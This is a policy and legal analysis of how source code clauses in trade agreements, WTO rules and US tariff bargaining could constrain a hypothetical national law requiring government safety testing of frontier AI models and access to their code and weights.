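Whether the exception applies can depend on who tests the model. The USMCA's exception covers code made available to "the regulatory body". Britain's AI Security Institute described itself at its founding as "not a regulator", so an institute with the same design in a USMCA country might not qualify. The country could solve this by giving the institute regulatory powers or by having an existing regulator collect the code.

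A regulator could perhaps hire a private auditor as a contractor, but the USMCA exception would not cover a law that ordered developers to give their code directly to a private firm. This is a practical problem because a private market in AI auditing is already emerging, and governments may want to use these firms' expertise.

The UK–Ukraine agreement lets a designated conformity assessment body demand the source code but does not define that term, so Jones and colleagues cannot tell whether it includes the private auditors on whom Britain hopes to rely. They suggest defining the exception by the task, so that it covers any assessment "carried out by or on behalf of" a regulator or court. They would also like to allow access for trade unions and consumer groups that want to examine a system before an employer or shop introduces it. The current text does not provide for this.

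### Which kinds of access evaluators need

An evaluator might want more than source code. Jones and colleagues use categories from a 2024 paper by Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and others, which argues that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

| Kind of access | What the evaluator can study | Likely treatment under a source code clause |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and actions | Allowed |
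| White-box | The weights, the values inside the model as it works, and how changes to the weights would affect its output | Uncertain in most treaties |
| Outside-the-box | The code, training methods, data, documentation and the company's own test results | Ban covers the code and perhaps the data |

The clauses matter little for the tests that governments run most often. The British institute's hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, required unusual cooperation from OpenAI but no source code. The Malaysian and Cambodian texts may be an exception, because a strict reader might treat even a compulsory test as a demand for "access to a particular technology". But the rest of the quoted sentence suggests that it concerns know-how, so this reading is weak.

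Source code alone reveals little about a frontier model, because two models can run on the same code and behave very differently if their weights differ. A regulator would learn more from the code of an ordinary program, such as one that ranks benefit claims by fixed rules. A frontier model's code would mainly help the regulator check how the developer trained the model and built the safeguards around it.

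Regulators lose more when they can't access a model's weights. With the weights, an evaluator can examine the model's internal workings as it runs, or train it further to see what someone who stole it could make it do. A developer can offer some of this access through its own systems, but then the developer controls the test conditions. Jones and colleagues argue that weak black-box audits can do harm by giving the public false confidence. They also admit that nobody yet knows how much disclosure a good evaluation of a large model will require.

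That uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about binding promises. A source code clause hinders safety testers little today, but treaties are slow to change, and by 2035 evaluators may need kinds of access that no one considered when negotiating a clause in 2015.

### The critics' case and their two remedies

Kristina Irion, a law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, made an early case against the clauses in her 2022 paper *Algorithms Off-limits?*, warning that accountability would suffer if trade law restricted access to source code. Jones and colleagues, including Irion, draw on that paper and others to explain that inspectors with early access to the code may find an unlawful practice before a product reaches consumers. Without that access, the authorities may learn of it only after someone has been harmed.

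Canadian critics make a similar complaint about the USMCA, which Canadians call CUSMA. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* warns that Article 19.16 could hinder rules on new AI systems and on social media algorithms that affect children's mental health. The clause could also weaken "right to repair" laws, which sometimes depend on access to code and diagnostic tools.

The Oxford-led group adds that the clauses bring companies little in return. Governments that force companies to disclose source code have not signed treaties containing these clauses, so the clauses mostly bind countries that were not forcing disclosure. A company normally cannot enforce a clause itself and has to persuade its government to bring a dispute, but it can enforce its rights under intellectual property and trade secrets law in a national court.

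These are strong points, though the first could become dated. China applied to join the CPTPP in 2021, and the clause would bind it if it joined. Existing members could also use the clause to resist future pressure at home to make such demands.

Of the two remedies Jones and colleagues propose, they prefer dropping source code clauses and relying on the trade secrets articles that many agreements already have. Those articles could prohibit accessing or using code in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", and explicitly exempt regulators' work on AI risks. A ministry would breach such a rule by passing a developer's code to a competitor, but not by testing the code securely. The group acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that companies would depend on foreign courts to enforce their rights.

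Their second choice is to rewrite the clause. The new text would define source code narrowly, describe permitted assessments by their purpose and allow a wider range of testers. They would also add a broad exception for regulation, modelled on the privacy article in the EU–New Zealand agreement, which lets each government take the measures "it deems appropriate". A similar exception for AI would protect the example law almost completely. It would also give a government that wanted to steal code an easy excuse, so companies would have to rely mainly on the safeguards on disclosure for protection.

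The group also asks governments to review a related commitment on cryptography. Article 132-O of the UK–Ukraine agreement bars either government from requiring companies to use a particular cryptographic algorithm in commercial products, with exceptions for government purchases and some other cases. A safety law that required developers to protect their model weights with a specific form of encryption could conflict with this ban, even if it did not require access to source code.

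### The case for keeping the clauses

Industry mainly argues that the rules have worked. In its comments on the USMCA review, CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, calls the agreement's digital commitments "remarkably durable and sufficiently flexible" to accommodate changes in national law. It also notes that other countries have copied many of them, including the limits on forced disclosure of source code, into agreements that do not include the United States. This shows that governments saw some value in the clauses, but it is weaker evidence that the clauses leave enough room for AI safety, because some of the countries that copied them also rewrote the exceptions.

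A better economic argument for source code clauses is that they give companies certainty. Morita-Jaeger, Borchert and colleagues (2025) point out in *A data and digital trade policy for the UK* that digital products cost a lot to develop but little to supply to another customer, so companies gain from knowing they can sell in many markets on stable terms. Frontier models are an extreme case. A developer that feared losing its weights to a foreign competitor might stay out of a market altogether, leaving users there, such as hospitals, without the model.

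The evidence for the size of this benefit is indirect. Morita-Jaeger and colleagues cite a study of 143 trade agreements that cover services. Ambitious agreements raised services trade between their members by an estimated 15 to 65 per cent. The study measured the effect of whole packages of commitments, so it can't show how much a source code clause contributes.

Lawyers who are more comfortable with the clauses rely on the exceptions. Mitchell, Let and Tang, in *AI Regulation and the Protection of Source Code* (2023), advise regulators to specify the level of protection they want and to demand code only in exceptional cases, where an AI system poses a high risk to public order, public morals, or life and health. On this view, a government can defend a demand for code if it has carefully chosen which systems to target.

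This advice suits frontier AI better than it suits most software. The example law already covers only a small number of models, and governments have agreed in writing that such models could cause catastrophic harm. The advice would be much more restrictive for a regulator checking thousands of hiring programs for bias. Even for frontier AI, though, a law that demands code and weights from every developer before any testing is broader than the three lawyers recommend.

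### The effect on the EU's AI Act and on New Zealand

Source code clauses have influenced at least one major AI law without a trade dispute. Jones and colleagues report that the EU had to scale back its ambitions for the AI Act during drafting to stay consistent with its trade agreements. They cite a 2023 Euractiv article by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*.

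The EU AI Act's provision on source code access became narrower during drafting. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, national authorities could obtain the source code of a high-risk AI system on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess whether the system complied. Under the final Act, they must also have first tried all the tests and audits they can run with the company's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Trade commitments may not explain the whole change, since companies had their own reasons to lobby for secrecy.

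The lost power is fairly modest, because authorities can still obtain the code when it matters most and the Commission has a separate power to request the source code of general-purpose models. But the episode shows that a clause can shape a law while officials are still writing it, and such effects are easy to miss because they produce no ruling.

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal objected to the CPTPP's source code clause, finding that the clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about biased assumptions in algorithm design and training data. People who suspect that an algorithm treats them unfairly may need someone to inspect it, and the clause makes that harder.

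New Zealand has retreated from source code clauses less completely than Jones and colleagues suggest. Its agreement with the UK has none, but the agreement it signed with the EU in 2023 has a source code article, whose wording their own brief cites.

The EU itself has kept asking for the clauses, and its digital trade agreement with Singapore includes one, as Geist notes.

### The American reversal

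In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the United States withdrew its support for source code clauses, which it had done more than any other country to spread. It also stopped backing international rules on free data flows, the location of servers and non-discrimination between digital products. According to Jones and colleagues, it said such rules could restrict the room governments need to regulate AI and other digital technologies, which was a large part of the critics' argument.

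The withdrawal had limited practical effect. It concerned future rules, especially those under negotiation at the WTO, and left the USMCA clause in force. That clause continued to protect American companies in Canada and Mexico, and to bind the US government in the same way.

By 2025 the United States was asking for source code clauses again. Of the tariff deals that Giardini examined, only those with Malaysia and Cambodia contain one. Both clauses are broader than the USMCA's because their bans also cover technology and proprietary knowledge of any kind.

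The new clauses also differ from the old ones in whom they bind. Under the USMCA, "no Party" may demand source code, so the limit also applies to the United States. The Malaysian and Cambodian clauses restrict only Malaysia and Cambodia, and they protect only "U.S. persons". The United States can therefore shield its companies abroad without giving up any power to inspect foreign software at home. This addresses the American concern in 2023 about its own freedom to regulate, but it does not protect the two partners' freedom to do so.

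### British policy on source code

Britain has accepted source code clauses in the CPTPP and in agreements with the EU, Australia, Singapore and Ukraine, and has gradually widened the exceptions. In 2024 the House of Lords International Agreements Committee opened an inquiry into data and digital trade. The committee asked how the government should balance the right to regulate, including access to source code, against treaty commitments that protect software developers.

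Jones, Collins and colleagues submitted written evidence arguing that existing source code clauses take too little account of the need to regulate AI. They urged the government to check whether it had enough concrete evidence to keep including them, and to seek changes to older agreements, starting with the CPTPP. They also objected that industry had regularly advised on Britain's policy through an official group, since disbanded, while trade unions, consumer groups and academics had no similar channel. They proposed a new group that would include the AI Safety Institute, one of the bodies that would be most affected if a treaty limited access to models.

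The CPTPP members have since had a chance to reopen the clause. The UK government's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) General Review Report* (2025) recommends negotiating AI provisions and upgrading the rules for data flows, cybersecurity and consumer protection. It does not name source code, but its list of rules to upgrade is not exhaustive. In June 2026 ministers told officials to speed up the work, according to DFAT's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026). If the members add an article encouraging safe AI but leave Article 14.17 unchanged, regulators will still have no explicit right to see the code.

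The most important treaty for Britain's frontier AI policy may be one it has not yet concluded with the United States. None of Britain's existing source code clauses protects American owners of software, so a British version of the example law could demand code from OpenAI or Anthropic without breaching them. Demanding code from France's Mistral would be harder, because the EU–UK agreement protects it. In 2025 Britain and the United States agreed to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions", according to the deal text that Giardini reproduces. If those provisions included a clause like Malaysia's, Britain would lose much of its freedom to demand access to the models it most wants to test.

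## How WTO law would treat a national AI safety rule

WTO law binds all 166 members, whether or not they have signed a source code clause. The main WTO agreements date from 1994 and do not mention AI. If a member complained about the example law, a panel would first decide which agreement applied, then whether the law breached it and, if so, whether an exception excused the breach. A law that required safety tests would have a good chance of being upheld, but the demand for every developer's code and weights would be much harder to defend.

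### Whether a model is a good or a service

Two main sets of WTO rules could apply to a frontier model. Goods fall under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which sets rules for product regulations, standards and testing. Services fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The difference matters because many GATS duties apply only to sectors a government has chosen to open.

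Sekine writes in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that AI can be a good or a service, depending largely on how the seller delivers it.

| Product | What crosses the border | Rules that probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Hardware | Goods rules, though the example law does not cover chips |
| Robot with a frontier model inside | A machine | Goods rules, including the TBT Agreement |
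| Downloaded model | A file that the seller could also ship on a disk | Disputed |
| Paid access to a model online | Questions and answers | Services rules |

A music album on a CD is a good, but WTO members have long disagreed about whether the same album is a good or a service when it is downloaded. The EU favours applying services rules to such products. Sekine gives an example of the same problem with AI, a navigation system that a driver can buy as a phone app or as a separate device.

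Governments have mostly avoided the issue. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) found little consistency in the product codes they choose when notifying the WTO of a new product rule. The EU listed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya listed an AI code of practice under electrical machinery.

The example law covers a model however the company sells it, so a complaint would probably cite both the goods rules and the services rules. The services rules matter most for the Chilean hospitals that buy access online. The goods rules would matter if a hospital imported a scanner with a frontier model inside.

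### The example law under the TBT Agreement

The TBT Agreement covers technical regulations, voluntary standards and conformity assessment. Under the Appellate Body's test, a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down characteristics for it and make compliance mandatory.

The example law fits none of these categories well. It requires a test but no particular result, so it does not set any characteristic a model must have. It may not count as conformity assessment either, because the model has no requirement to meet. In a dispute over European biofuel rules, a panel read "procedure" broadly enough to include verification, certification and auditing, but the procedure still had to relate to a requirement. If the law fell outside the TBT Agreement, GATT's more general rules would govern it.

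A government could solve this by adding a pass mark, such as a requirement that a model refuse to help build a biological weapon. That would make the test more useful and easier to classify. Rules on how a company trains its models would be less certain to qualify. The Appellate Body has said that a production method needs a sufficient link to the product's characteristics, but it declined to say what counts as sufficient. Azevedo raises a similar doubt about the EU AI Act, because privacy and human rights may not be characteristics of an AI system.

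With a pass mark in place, the law would have to satisfy several duties.

Article 2.1 applies the WTO's two non-discrimination duties to technical regulations. A law can breach them without naming any country. In 2012 the United States lost a case over a ban on flavoured cigarettes that covered clove cigarettes, mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol ones, mostly American. The Appellate Body accepts a heavier burden on imports only if that burden results entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Chile could defend a threshold based on dangerous capabilities even if every model above it were foreign, but it would struggle if it had set the threshold just high enough to exempt a Chilean model of similar ability.

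Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not be more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. The listed objectives include national security and the protection of human health or safety. A panel must also take account of "the risks non-fulfilment would create", which helps a government defend a rule meant to prevent an unlikely but very large disaster.

The demand for weights is open to challenge under Article 5, which covers testing. A test must be no stricter than the government needs to be confident that products comply, and officials may ask only for the information they need to assess compliance. If the law sets a standard for the answers a model gives the public, officials can test the model through the company's interface, without the weights. They would have a better case for the weights if the law required a model to stay safe after a thief had stolen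 and retrained it.

Frontier models also change after release. At a 2023 session of the WTO's TBT Committee, members discussed the difficulty of regulating digital products that change over time, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. Article 5.2.7 of the TBT Agreement limits retesting of an altered product to what officials need to establish that it still complies. A full retest after every minor update would probably breach it.

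Finally, the government would have to notify the WTO under Article 2.9, which applies when a proposed regulation could significantly affect trade and either departs from international standards or has none to follow. The government must publish a notice early, tell the WTO Secretariat which products the rule covers and why, provide copies on request and consider comments. Article 5.6 sets similar duties for testing procedures. A government can skip these steps in a safety or security emergency, but it must then notify the WTO as soon as it adopts the measure.

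### How a testing standard would gain legal weight

International standards are voluntary, but the TBT Agreement gives them legal force. Under Article 2.4, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective. Under Article 2.5, a panel presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows such a standard and pursues one of the agreement's listed objectives. The complaining government can try to rebut the presumption.

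If an international body agreed on a minimum level of resistance to misuse for frontier models, a country could copy that level into law and start any dispute with an advantage that Mexico lacked in the corn case.

But the presumption is hard to obtain. When other countries challenged its plain packaging rules for tobacco, Australia claimed the presumption by citing guidelines that governments had adopted under a World Health Organization treaty. The panel held that the guidelines did not meet the definition of a standard, partly because they did not provide product requirements "for common and repeated use". It also held that a regulation must be in accordance with the standard, not merely draw on parts of it, and that the government claiming the presumption must prove that its regulation qualifies. Australia won the case on other grounds.

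The presumption also covers only technical regulations, so it would protect a pass mark but not the test itself. For testing, Article 5.4 requires governments to use relevant international guides as a basis, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and safety. A government that followed an agreed testing method would have a strong answer to a claim that its test was excessive. But a weak testing standard could make the example law harder to defend than having no standard. If the agreed method used only a model's public interface, a government that demanded weights would have to explain why that method was inappropriate.

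#### Who could write the standard

Unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety, the TBT Agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000 the TBT Committee adopted six principles for international standards, one of which is that membership of a standards body should be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The Appellate Body has interpreted this strictly, to mean that any country expressing interest in joining should automatically receive an invitation.

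The international network of AI institutes would therefore have trouble qualifying unless any WTO member could join. It could instead pass its methods to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose joint committee on AI is a more plausible source of standards. By August 2024 that committee had published 31 standards and was working on 36 more. It had 40 participating members and 25 observers, but few were from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia.

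*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside auditors can certify compliance, but it does not specify which abilities would make a model too dangerous to sell. Azevedo finds that many AI standards work more like guidelines and leave countries wide discretion, which makes it hard to show that a law is "in accordance with" them.

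Agreeing on a stricter standard would be partly political. China aims to lead in AI standards by 2035 and has signed more than 100 bilateral agreements on standards, mostly with developing countries. The United States and the EU have become more active in response. A standard could still be easier to agree on than a treaty, because experts can settle on a measurement method without deciding which governments must use it. For the same reason, a standard would not oblige any government to test a model.

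### The example law as a regulation of services

Some GATS duties, including most-favoured-nation treatment, apply to nearly all services, even in sectors that a government has never opened to foreigners. Other duties depend on Chile's schedule, which lists the sectors it has opened and the limits it has kept. A panel may read that schedule broadly, as happened in the gambling case.

If the schedule covers the service, Article XVI bars certain limits on market access, including caps on the number of suppliers. Sekine thinks the EU AI Act could breach this rule where it keeps an AI service off the market. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body treated a ban on online supply as a quota of zero. The example law differs in principle because any number of companies can sell once officials have tested their models. But if the country passed the law before it had a working laboratory, nobody could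 sell a new frontier model there, which would look much like a quota of zero.

Article VI covers domestic regulation, including licensing and technical standards. Negotiators' working definition of technical standards includes rules on the characteristics of a service and how a company supplies it, so Sekine believes many of the EU's AI rules could qualify. In sectors listed in a government's schedule, such rules must not be more burdensome than necessary "to ensure the quality of the service", and a licensing procedure must not in itself restrict supply.

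That wording suits a licence for accountants better than a test for frontier AI. A model can give a hospital excellent answers and still help someone attack a power grid, so the danger has little to do with the quality customers experience. A government might therefore have to rely on an exception to justify the most important part of its test.

A complainant under Article VI must also show that the rule undermines the commitment in a way nobody could reasonably have expected when the government made it. That may not be difficult for a commitment from the 1990s, when few negotiators would have expected a government to inspect a computer program before anyone could use it.

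Some members have since accepted newer rules on domestic regulation by writing them into their schedules. Kazakhstan's took effect on 27 October 2026, according to the WTO's *Services domestic regulation disciplines enter into force for Kazakhstan* (2026). These rules mainly concern clear procedures and fair handling of applications. A developer waiting a year for an overworked laboratory would have a stronger complaint in a country that had accepted the rules.

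### Whether the general exception would save the law

If the law breached GATT or GATS, the government could invoke that agreement's general exceptions (GATT Article XX or GATS Article XIV). The TBT Agreement has no general exceptions because applying Article 2.2 already involves weighing a regulation's purpose against its effect on trade.

Both general exceptions cover measures necessary to protect human life or health. The GATS exception also covers measures necessary to maintain public order, but only where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. Preventing catastrophic AI harm would very probably qualify as a purpose under these provisions, because panels give governments considerable freedom to decide what they value, and the United States and China both accepted at Bletchley that frontier AI could cause such harm.

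When the WTO's Appellate Body upheld France's asbestos ban in 2001, it held that governments may choose their own level of health protection and need not quantify the risk. A government defending an AI safety rule would therefore not have to calculate the probability of a disaster. But asbestos had already killed many people, whereas the worst AI risks are forecasts. A government would find it easier to prove the danger of cyberattacks, using results such as AISI's Zero Energy tests, than the danger of a model escaping human control.

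The harder part is proving that the law is necessary. A panel weighs the importance of the objective, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. It then asks whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available.

Preventing mass deaths is obviously important, but it is not obvious how much the example law would contribute to that goal, because a model can do badly in its test and still go on sale. The government could answer that the results warn hospitals and help them protect themselves, which is a real but modest benefit. If officials could block a dangerous model, the law would contribute more but also restrict trade more. It would contribute little in the case of a model whose weights were already free to download.

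The complainant would then suggest that officials could instead test the model through an interface, demand its weights only when a result worried them, or rely on tests by the developer's home government. Chile could reply that it has no right to American test results and that an interface controlled by the developer may conceal something. These are reasonable answers, but they make a stronger case for deeper access to some models than for automatic access to all of them.

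Even a necessary law must meet the exception's opening conditions. The United States lost the gambling case on these conditions. Chile would have to apply the law consistently and could not exempt a comparable domestic model without a good reason related to safety.

Experts have reached different conclusions about whether the EU AI Act complies with WTO law. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the Act's bans on certain AI systems could conflict with both the GATS and the TBT Agreement. Sekine concludes that a panel could find the Act consistent with WTO law, but dislikes how heavily that result depends on exceptions and would prefer newer rules in trade agreements.

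### Why the security exception is a poor fit

GATT and GATS also let a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The phrase suggests that governments can judge this for themselves, as the United States has long argued. But the exception applies only in listed circumstances. The most relevant is a "war or other emergency in international relations".

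A WTO panel first interpreted the security exception in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, and ruled for Russia. Ukraine had complained that Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and other countries after relations collapsed in 2014. The panel held that it could decide objectively whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. An emergency could be an armed conflict, a latent conflict, a serious crisis or general instability in or around a state, but ordinary political or economic differences were not enough. Once that test was met, Russia had wide freedom to define its security interests and choose its response, provided it acted in good faith and the measures could plausibly protect those interests.

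The United States lost several cases under a similar approach. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate cases. In December 2022 the panels found that the global metal surplus behind the tariffs was not an emergency in international relations. Another panel that month, in a case about labels on goods from Hong Kong, said that an emergency need not involve defence or military interests, but still ruled against the United States. The United States appealed all these decisions to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so none took legal effect.

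Catastrophic AI risk fits this exception badly for two reasons. The danger usually comes from a company's product rather than a breakdown in relations between states. The exception also requires the government to act during an emergency, whereas the example law is meant to prevent one. Sekine likewise doubts that the EU AI Act could rely on the emergency clause in peacetime.

A government would have a much better case for restricting a foreign state's models if that state had used a frontier model in a major cyberattack. Separate clauses cover supplies for the military and action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace. A binding Security Council resolution on frontier AI might therefore protect a testing law, but both the United States and China could veto it.

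The TBT Agreement is more permissive because Article 2.2 lists national security as a legitimate objective without requiring an emergency. India once argued that its telecommunications rules fell outside the agreement because they had a security purpose. The United States pointed to the list in Article 2.2, according to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025). On the American reading, security is a legitimate reason for a product rule, but the rule must still be no more restrictive than necessary.

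### What members have said about AI rules

Members have discussed AI laws mainly in the TBT Committee, where any government can raise a "specific trade concern" about another's measure. By July 2024 governments had notified around 500 measures on digital products, from connected devices to AI, and Azevedo counted 51 trade concerns about them. Lachmann used a somewhat different definition and found 47 by mid-2025, 25 of them from 2020 or later.

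The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO in November 2021. It listed the Act's objectives as consumer protection, health and safety, quality requirements and harmonisation, and said the draft contained only the minimum necessary requirements. In March 2022 China raised eight points. Among other things, it asked the EU to narrow the definition of AI systems and to remove the authorities' power to obtain source code. The EU replied that its definition drew on the OECD's, and that its conditions on access to code balanced intellectual property against safety. China later questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the penalties.

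The discussion seems to have changed little. China stopped asking for a new definition, and the definition in the final Act remained broad. The source code provision became narrower, though not necessarily because of China. Lachmann concludes that the EU used its replies more to explain the law than to take suggestions.

Other digital disputes have been even less productive. Members raised one concern about Chinese cybersecurity measures 37 times between 2011 and 2023. China, the EU or the United States took part in 46 of the 47 concerns in Lachmann's database, while smaller developing countries rarely took part. Chile could use the committee to question an American or Chinese AI rule, but few countries of its size have raised digital concerns there.

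The committee is still useful for early warning. A government planning the example law would learn which members objected, and developers would have time to prepare. The committee also held a session on standards for AI and other emerging technologies in November 2025, so members can discuss testing methods there without starting a dispute.

### What a ruling would be worth without an Appellate Body

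If the United States successfully challenged the example law, Chile could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and keep testing. A Chinese complaint would be more dangerous for Chile because both countries, unlike the United States, belong to the group that has agreed to use arbitration for appeals, so a ruling between them could become binding.

The same weakness would affect a Chilean complaint. If the United States adopted a testing law that unfairly excluded a Chilean model, Chile could win before a panel but get nothing after an appeal. Lachmann notes that members have raised trade concerns more often since the Appellate Body stopped working. Only 11 of the 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement led to findings under it. None of the concerns about AI has reached a panel, so predictions about the example law rest on cases about cigarettes, asbestos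 and gambling.

### The 2026 ministerial conference and the e-commerce agreement

WTO ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 failed to extend a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions that had been in place since 1998. It expired on 30 March, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). USTR blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026). The think tank IISD explains that the failure also held up a plan for reforming the WTO, because members had made its adoption conditional on a deal on digital duties.

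Since the e-commerce moratorium lapsed, WTO rules no longer stop a government from trying to charge customs duties on a downloaded model, unless it has promised not to in another agreement. Nineteen members made that promise to one another in May, in a pact described in Digital Watch's *WTO members form duty-free pact after e-commerce moratorium lapses*. None of this affects a government's right to test a model. The conference also did not decide whether a download is a good or a service.

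On 28 March, 66 members also agreed to go ahead with a separate Agreement on Electronic Commerce. The text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), applies to measures "affecting trade by electronic means", which probably covers the example law. Its preamble recognises the right to regulate and the importance of "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies". A government could cite that language to defend its law, but the preamble creates no duty to test AI systems.

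The main provisions cover matters such as electronic signatures, invoices, payments, spam and customs duties. The factsheet in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) lists nothing on AI or source code. Negotiators had considered provisions on source code and data flows, but the Biden administration had them removed, according to Kanth. The omission leaves governments freer to inspect AI models than many recent trade agreements do. The agreement states that it does not diminish its parties' rights and obligations under existing WTO law, so a panel would still judge the example law mainly under the 1994 rules.

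The agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, which its 67 current participants hope to reach by mid-2027 (MLex, 2026). Switzerland is consulting on it until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*). The United States has not joined, and Kanth reports that its objections included the security exceptions.

The agreement's legal status is also in dispute. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which the participants have not obtained. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan accepts the agreement's substance but objects to the use of WTO staff and institutions, including in disputes. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive countries'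 acceptances, and the EU disagreed. The October General Council meeting ended without decisions on WTO reform or the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The agreement lets its parties return to subjects they left out, which could include AI testing. Any new rule would bind only the countries that accepted it, and at present those would not include the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

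## How trade bargaining since 2025 has shaped AI regulation

A government with a good legal defence for an AI law may still drop the law if keeping it would cost its exporters too much. Since 2025 the United States has used tariffs to press other countries to change their digital rules, whether or not those rules breach a trade agreement. Several governments have withdrawn or delayed digital taxes as a result. They have signed only vague promises on AI. The evidence that they delayed AI laws to please Washington is mostly second-hand.

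### How a tariff threat reaches an AI law

Suppose Chile adopted the example law and American developers complained. At the WTO, the US government would have to show that the law broke a rule, and Chile could invoke an exception. In a tariff negotiation, the US government could threaten to put a tariff on Chilean wine without showing that Chile had broken any rule. Chile's evidence that frontier models are dangerous would then matter only if it persuaded the American negotiators.

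The threat works by shifting the cost of the law onto people who have nothing to do with AI. Winemakers would lose sales within months and would press their government to settle. The benefits of testing frontier models are spread across many people and are hard to see, because they are largely accidents that never happen. The law would therefore be an easy concession for a trade minister to make, especially if it were still a draft. Only a country that imports a lot can bargain this way, so Chile could not do the same to the United States.

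Chile might then sign a tariff deal with the United States, as other countries have done since 2025 in exchange for lower or stable American tariffs. It could also narrow the law, delay it or enforce it lightly without signing anything. Researchers would find that harder to trace than a signed deal, which they can read, because a ministry that quietly shelves a draft leaves little evidence of its reasons.

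### The American case against foreign digital rules

The US campaign began with a February 2025 memorandum that put foreign digital policy under scrutiny. As Giardini explains, the US government opposes rules "designed to transfer significant funds" away from American companies, and an American official called EU fines on technology companies a "novel form of economic extortion". Officials also present foreign rules on online content as a threat to free speech.

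They complain that AI law slows innovation, and have attacked "excessive regulation" and a "European model of fear and overregulation". Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under-secretary for economic affairs, argued in June 2026 that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

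The claim that foreign rules single out American companies has some substance, because rules that apply only to companies above a certain size fall mostly on American ones. A frontier AI law in almost any country would also fall mostly on American companies, since they develop so many of the models.

But the US government imposes its own controls on AI, and mainly resists those that other governments place on American companies. In the same month as Helberg's speech, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its latest models. Helberg also defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced American models.

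### What the Global Trade Alert study found

Giardini looked for the effects of this pressure in a study that the monitoring group Global Trade Alert published in December 2025. He read the available tariff deals for promises on digital policy. He then used the Digital Policy Alert, a database of government actions on digital matters, to compare the eight months before the American memorandum with the eight months after it. The database had 2,428 entries for the earlier period and 2,328 for the later one.

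By his count, seven deals include commitments against digital services taxes, eight protect data flows and ten support a permanent WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. None of the passages he quotes from these deals contains a promise about AI safety or AI law. The AI language is in separate technology agreements.

The database also shows changes in countries' own policies. Entries on direct taxes fell by more than half, and new restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter. Laws, regulations and enforcement on data flows fell more than non-binding guidance did. The total number of entries fell by only 4 per cent, so a general slowdown in digital policy cannot explain drops this large.

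Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused these changes. The comparison has no group of countries that escaped the pressure, and some governments were already changing course. India, for example, abolished its 6 per cent levy on digital advertising in April 2025, but had already removed a 2 per cent levy on online sales in 2024. The link is much clearer in Canada, which rescinded its digital services tax in June 2025 to continue trade talks with the United States.

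Giardini's study gives figures for taxes and data but has no comparable count for AI rules. He calls the effect of trade bargaining on AI limited so far and finds it mainly in international agreements. His tax and data figures are therefore not evidence that governments regulated AI less.

### Promises that could affect an AI law

A tariff deal can restrict AI law without mentioning AI. Giardini lists five deals, with Argentina, Cambodia, Guatemala, Malaysia and South Korea, in which the partner promises not to discriminate against American companies or digital products. The Thai text he reproduces contains a similar promise. None of these deals defines discrimination, and he warns that rules with size thresholds might count.

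Malaysia could face the same complaint if it adopted the example law. It could answer by citing a footnote it negotiated, which confirms its "right to regulate in the public interest". Cambodia has no such footnote. Both countries also accepted limits on demanding source code.

Under their deals with the United States, Malaysia and Cambodia also each "shall consult with the United States" before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The clause does not define those interests or specify who decides, and the United States accepted no matching duty.

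The clause covers agreements, not national laws, so it would not apply to the example law. It could apply if Malaysia and its neighbours negotiated a treaty requiring tests of frontier models. The United States could then object before anyone signed, when the text is easiest to change. It would not have a veto, but a government that relies on lower American tariffs might not feel free to ignore the objection.

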